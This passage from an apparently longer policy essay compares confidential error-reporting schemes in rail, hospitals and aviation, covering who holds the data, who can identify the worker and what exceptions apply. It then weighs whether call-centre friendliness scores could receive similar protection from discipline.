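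In *Evaluating Processes, Outcomes, and Sustainability for FRA's Confidential Close Call Reporting System*, Multer, Safar and colleagues (2024) sorted the changes railroads made in response to reports. About 44 per cent were administrative or organisational, 27 per cent symbolic, 16 per cent engineering and 14 per cent behavioural. If most remedies change the organisation, managers seldom need the name of the person who made the mistake. The researchers praised NASA's work to keep reporters anonymous, but found weaker confidentiality at smaller railroads and a lack of ownership among managers.

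Trust takes time to build even with these protections. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Formative Evaluation of a Class I Railroad C3RS Pilot Demonstration* (2026) covers a pilot for engineers and conductors at three terminals of one large freight railroad. Workers doubted that the scheme would keep their reports confidential or protect them from discipline, and many reports had too little detail to analyse easily. The railroad had planned a 12-month pilot and had dropped earlier safety initiatives after a year, so workers had some reason to expect this one to end too. The evidence comes from the first nine months, when few workers could yet have seen colleagues report mistakes and go unpunished.

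Train crews have much less protection from cameras. In 2015 Congress ordered passenger railroads to install cameras facing the crew as well as the track, and the Federal Railroad Administration issued detailed rules in 2023. The law lets railroads use the recordings to check that crews follow operating rules, but forbids using them to retaliate against an employee. Rail unions objected that the footage would lead to discipline. The ban on retaliation gives crews little help, because disciplining an engineer for a violation caught on camera is not obviously retaliation. An engineer could report a close call in confidence while the railroad held a recording of the same event.

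### Hospitals

In American hospitals, the analysis of a mistake has more protection than the person who made it. Under the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, a hospital can send error reports to an outside patient safety organisation. The material is then privileged, so courts and state disciplinary bodies generally can't demand or use it. Medical records aren't privileged, so an injured patient can still rely on them in a lawsuit.

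The Act also forbids a hospital to penalise a nurse for making such a report in good faith. It does not necessarily protect the nurse from punishment for the error, which the hospital may be able to establish from the medical record. Airline programmes have a similar gap in protection where independent evidence exists, but they give a union representative a say in what happens to the person who reported.

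Recordings of operating theatres are closer to call scoring, because they capture how members of a surgical team speak to each other. One such system, the OR Black Box, disguises faces and voices. Hospitals that use it generally delete the recordings within weeks and present them as a tool for improvement, not discipline, but they largely set these terms themselves and can change them.

### The conditions they share

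The aviation and rail schemes keep a worker's name away from discipline in different ways.

| Scheme | Who holds the data | Who can identify the worker | What can still lead to punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to NASA | NASA | Nobody, once NASA returns the strip | Crimes, accidents, evidence from elsewhere |
| Airline safety action programmes | The airline | The programme manager and often the committee | The Big Five, evidence from elsewhere |
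| Flight data monitoring | The airline | A gatekeeper, normally from the pilots' union | Criminal or deliberate acts, evidence from elsewhere |
| Rail close calls | NASA | NASA, until it removes the name | Whatever the railroad's agreement excludes |

An outside data holder is therefore useful but not essential. Airlines hold their own flight data, and the union's control over names provides much of the protection that NASA provides elsewhere. In the safety action programmes, which are the ones pilots left, a manager may see the captain's name, so protection depends on a ban on using the report and on the union's place on the committee.

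All the schemes have written exceptions, which let a regulator defend the scheme after a scandal and let a pilot know in advance what will not be forgiven. The El Paso case arose partly because one exception was so vague that the committee and the inspector interpreted it differently.

A regulator took part in all of the aviation and rail schemes, and at Delta and American it pressed the parties to return. A shared interest in safety probably helped too, since pilots and train crews can die in the accidents the schemes are meant to prevent. The SMART Union's *Confidential close call reporting proving worth* endorses the rail scheme in much the same terms as the regulator does, whereas unions and employers rarely agree so readily about call monitoring.

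### Whether friendliness scores could have the same protection

Under a reporting scheme, an airline or regulator gives up the chance to punish a mistake in exchange for information it might otherwise never have discovered. An employer that scores every call already has such information, so it gains little by protecting an agent who admits to having been curt.

Flight data monitoring is a closer match, because the recorder covers every flight whether or not the pilot reports anything. But airlines and pilots both had reason to demand protection, since the FAA could use the data against either. In a call centre, the employer is usually the only party that can punish agents. It has no comparable reason to ask for limits on the data, so the agents' union or works council, if they have one, has to bargain for them.

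Call centres would also have to treat independent evidence differently. Airlines may discipline a pilot over an event they learned about from another source, an exception that is tolerable partly because there is often no other source. Call centres that record everything always have one, so a manager could easily get round a bar on using scores for discipline. A call-centre scheme would therefore have to extend the bar to recordings, or let managers open recordings only after a complaint or in a random check.

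Flight data also measure something more definite. People may dispute why an aircraft banked at 45 degrees but not the angle itself, whereas a warmth score is itself open to dispute. This strengthens the case for copying the airlines' practice of having experienced colleagues check each event before it counts. A panel of call-centre agents would quickly recognise why a colleague had stayed silent with a crying caller, as pilots recognise a planned change of runway.

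Airlines and regulators accept limits on punishment because a near miss that nobody reports could lead to a crash. An unfriendly call does much less harm, so an employer has less to gain from honest reporting, but it also has less to lose by giving up discipline. If the FAA can forgo a fine for a captain who flew at the wrong altitude, a restaurant can forgo disciplining a cashier over a courtesy score. A call-centre scheme would still need an exception for abuse and fraud.

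A friendliness scheme would usually have no specialist regulator to press the parties to return to it after a dispute. Data protection authorities can stop unlawful monitoring, as in the Norwegian telecoms case, but they don't sit on a firm's committee or urge a union to rejoin a coaching programme. Firms that give legal or financial advice do have regulators, but these mainly look at whether clients received proper advice. For most employers, the nearest substitute is a collective agreement that an arbitrator can enforce. The American Airlines programme lapsed even with a regulator involved, so an agreement that either side could leave at will would offer agents little security.

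The airlines' use of combined data, which doesn't require anyone's name, would be the easiest part to adopt. When aircraft of every type descend too fast at one airport, the cause is probably the approach procedure and not the pilots. Similarly, if every team scores 60 for warmth on bereavement calls and 80 on other calls, the firm should check its script or the software before it looks at any agent.

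For the few cases where someone does, a gatekeeper chosen by the agents could contact the person concerned and report back only the circumstances. This would work best in a large call centre with a union and would do little in a small restaurant, where the rota can give away the name. In a firm without a union or works council, the employer would probably choose the gatekeeper, and agents would have little reason to trust that person with their names.
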